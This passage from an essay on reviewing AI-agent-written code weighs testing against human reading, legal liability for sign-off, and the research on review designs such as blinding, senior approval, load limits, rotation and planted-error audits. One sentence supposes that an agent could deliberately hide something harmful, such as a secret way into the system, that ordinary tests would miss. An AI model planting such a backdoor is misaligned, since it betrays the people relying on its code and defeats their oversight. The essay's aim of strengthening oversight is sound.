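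### Relying on tests instead of reading

Some programmers now think that reading agents' code isn't worth the time. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code and announced in July that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Instead, he set constraints on the agents, including several kinds of test and mutation testing, which puts small faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. He has since partly retreated from this approach.

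Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never been foolproof either. He thinks a process run by AI only needs to be better than the one it replaces. He doesn't claim that AI has reached that point, but he sees no inherent reason why it couldn't.

The earlier example supports the case for tests. An engineer who read every change caught one serious fault for every 29 hours of reading. If tests had already caught 90% of the faults, she would need about 286 hours to find one. She could write many more tests in that time, and each would run again on every later change, whereas she would have to reread the code carefully each time it changed.

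However, Seemann says that the most common mistake in writing tests is to leave one out, as the lens company's agent did with payments. Bun's port largely avoided this because people had already agreed what the program should do and had written tests for it over several years. A new feature such as the pause button does not come with existing tests.

Someone reading the code can also judge things that tests can't, such as how easy it will be to maintain. A program can pass every test and still be so confusing that nobody can safely change it. Tests written for ordinary use are also unlikely to find something harmful that an agent has deliberately hidden, such as a secret way into the system.

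Seemann also worries about liability. He imagines a judge telling a programmer that the court can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. He compares this to Denmark's June 2026 approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which left the human driver responsible for the car. He expects people to take the risk anyway.

Perhaps the best approach is for a person to read the tests, the request and the parts of the code where a mistake would be hard to reverse, then let machines check the rest. This works only if someone can explain why the tests are good enough.

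### Comparing sign-off designs

A company can try several ways to get people to check work before they sign off on it. Few researchers have tested any of them on software teams, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Design | What it might add | Evidence that people check better |
|---|---|---|
| A bare approval | Someone to ask afterwards | No clear benefit from a required second check of medicines |
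| A statement of what the reviewer checked | A claim that others can test | Mixed results from experiments on other judgements |
| A blinded second review | A judgement that the first reviewer can't influence | Little difference on average in small experiments |
| Approval by a senior colleague | More knowledge of what could go wrong | No direct test, and a risk that juniors defer |
| Limits on size and load | Enough time to read | Good reasons to expect a benefit, but no trial |
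| Rotation | One person who knows it is their turn | No direct test |
| Audits with planted errors | A measure of what reviewers catch | Useful for measurement, with less evidence of improvement |

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that signing a form at the top, before filling it in, made people more honest than signing at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers. In 2020, the same researchers and others reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The following year, another group published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

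There is therefore no good reason to move the signature to the top of a review form. The retraction removes what had seemed the best evidence that a trivial change to a form could make people behave better. It doesn't settle whether signing helps at all, because the experiments mainly compared people who signed in different places.

Stating what was checked requires more of a reviewer than signing a name. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students rate the performance of workers in a simulation, and those who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found in two experiments that having to justify a judgement made people less confident without making them more accurate. Explaining a judgement may help only when thinking harder could improve it, which wouldn't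 be the case for a reviewer who missed the billing program because they didn't know it existed.

A statement could still show what a reviewer had not checked. The lens company's colleague could have written, "I read the delivery program and did not check billing." The engineer, who had been counting on him to check it, would then have known that nobody had. That might have been more useful to her than his approval. But an agent can write a plausible statement in seconds, and a busy reviewer can paste in last week's. Statements are harder to fake when they describe something another person can repeat, such as a test with a paused customer.

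Cymek's pairs did about equally well with and without blinding. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study of breast screening, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI system's result, which then served as a third opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than two. This supports adding an independent reader, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from hiding the result. Independent checking may also be hard to enforce, since hospital nurses who were supposed to do it almost never did. Software could enforce blinding more reliably than a hospital ward can.

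Senior approval, which Amazon may or may not have introduced for AI-assisted changes, can help because a senior engineer is more likely to know which other programs a change could affect. But *The social context of accountability* tested 191 people who rated others' performance and found that those who had to answer to a supervisor whose opinion they knew were less accurate. A junior engineer who knows what her manager wants may look for reasons to agree with him. A company could reduce this risk by having her write down her opinion before she learns his.

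Senior engineers can also become a bottleneck. If six junior engineers each submit 500 lines of agent-written code a day, a senior engineer who reads 400 lines an hour would need seven and a half hours to review it all. She will soon have to choose between delaying everybody and approving code she hasn't read. A rule that sends her only certain kinds of change would make better use of her knowledge.

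Limits on size and load deal with this problem directly. A reviewer with two hours a day can read about 800 lines at that speed. A company with five such reviewers could accept 4,000 lines a day and either hold the rest or openly decide to rely on tests for it. Limiting only the size of each pull request would achieve less, because an agent can split 5,000 lines into ten requests of 500. No experiment seems to have tested whether a daily limit helps reviewers catch more faults, but no other sign-off design can make people read code they don't have time to read.

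Rotating reviewers should reduce diffusion of responsibility, because the volunteer's dilemma disappears when everybody knows whose turn it is. It also spreads knowledge of the code. But the person on duty may not know the part of the system that a change affects, so a team could let her pass the change to someone else who explicitly accepts it. Without explicit acceptance, each could believe the other was reviewing it.

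Of the study designs covered here, only planting errors measures checking directly. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to prepare and give a drug in a room with eight deliberate errors. They identified or avoided a median of six errors, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the required double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. A signed form would not have shown how many errors they caught or which steps they performed.

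A software team could do the same by occasionally adding a harmless fault to a copy of a change and seeing whether the reviewer notices. It should be careful about using the results to judge individuals. A reviewer who catches 70% of faults in the long run has about a 96% chance of catching between four and nine out of ten planted ones, but a much worse reviewer, who catches only 45%, still has a 73% chance of scoring in that range. With a hundred planted faults across the whole team, the measured catch rate would usually be within about nine or ten percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to tell whether review is working.

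The reviewers should also know that audits take place, even if they don't know when. In 2021, Linux maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after learning that researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed patches without permission.
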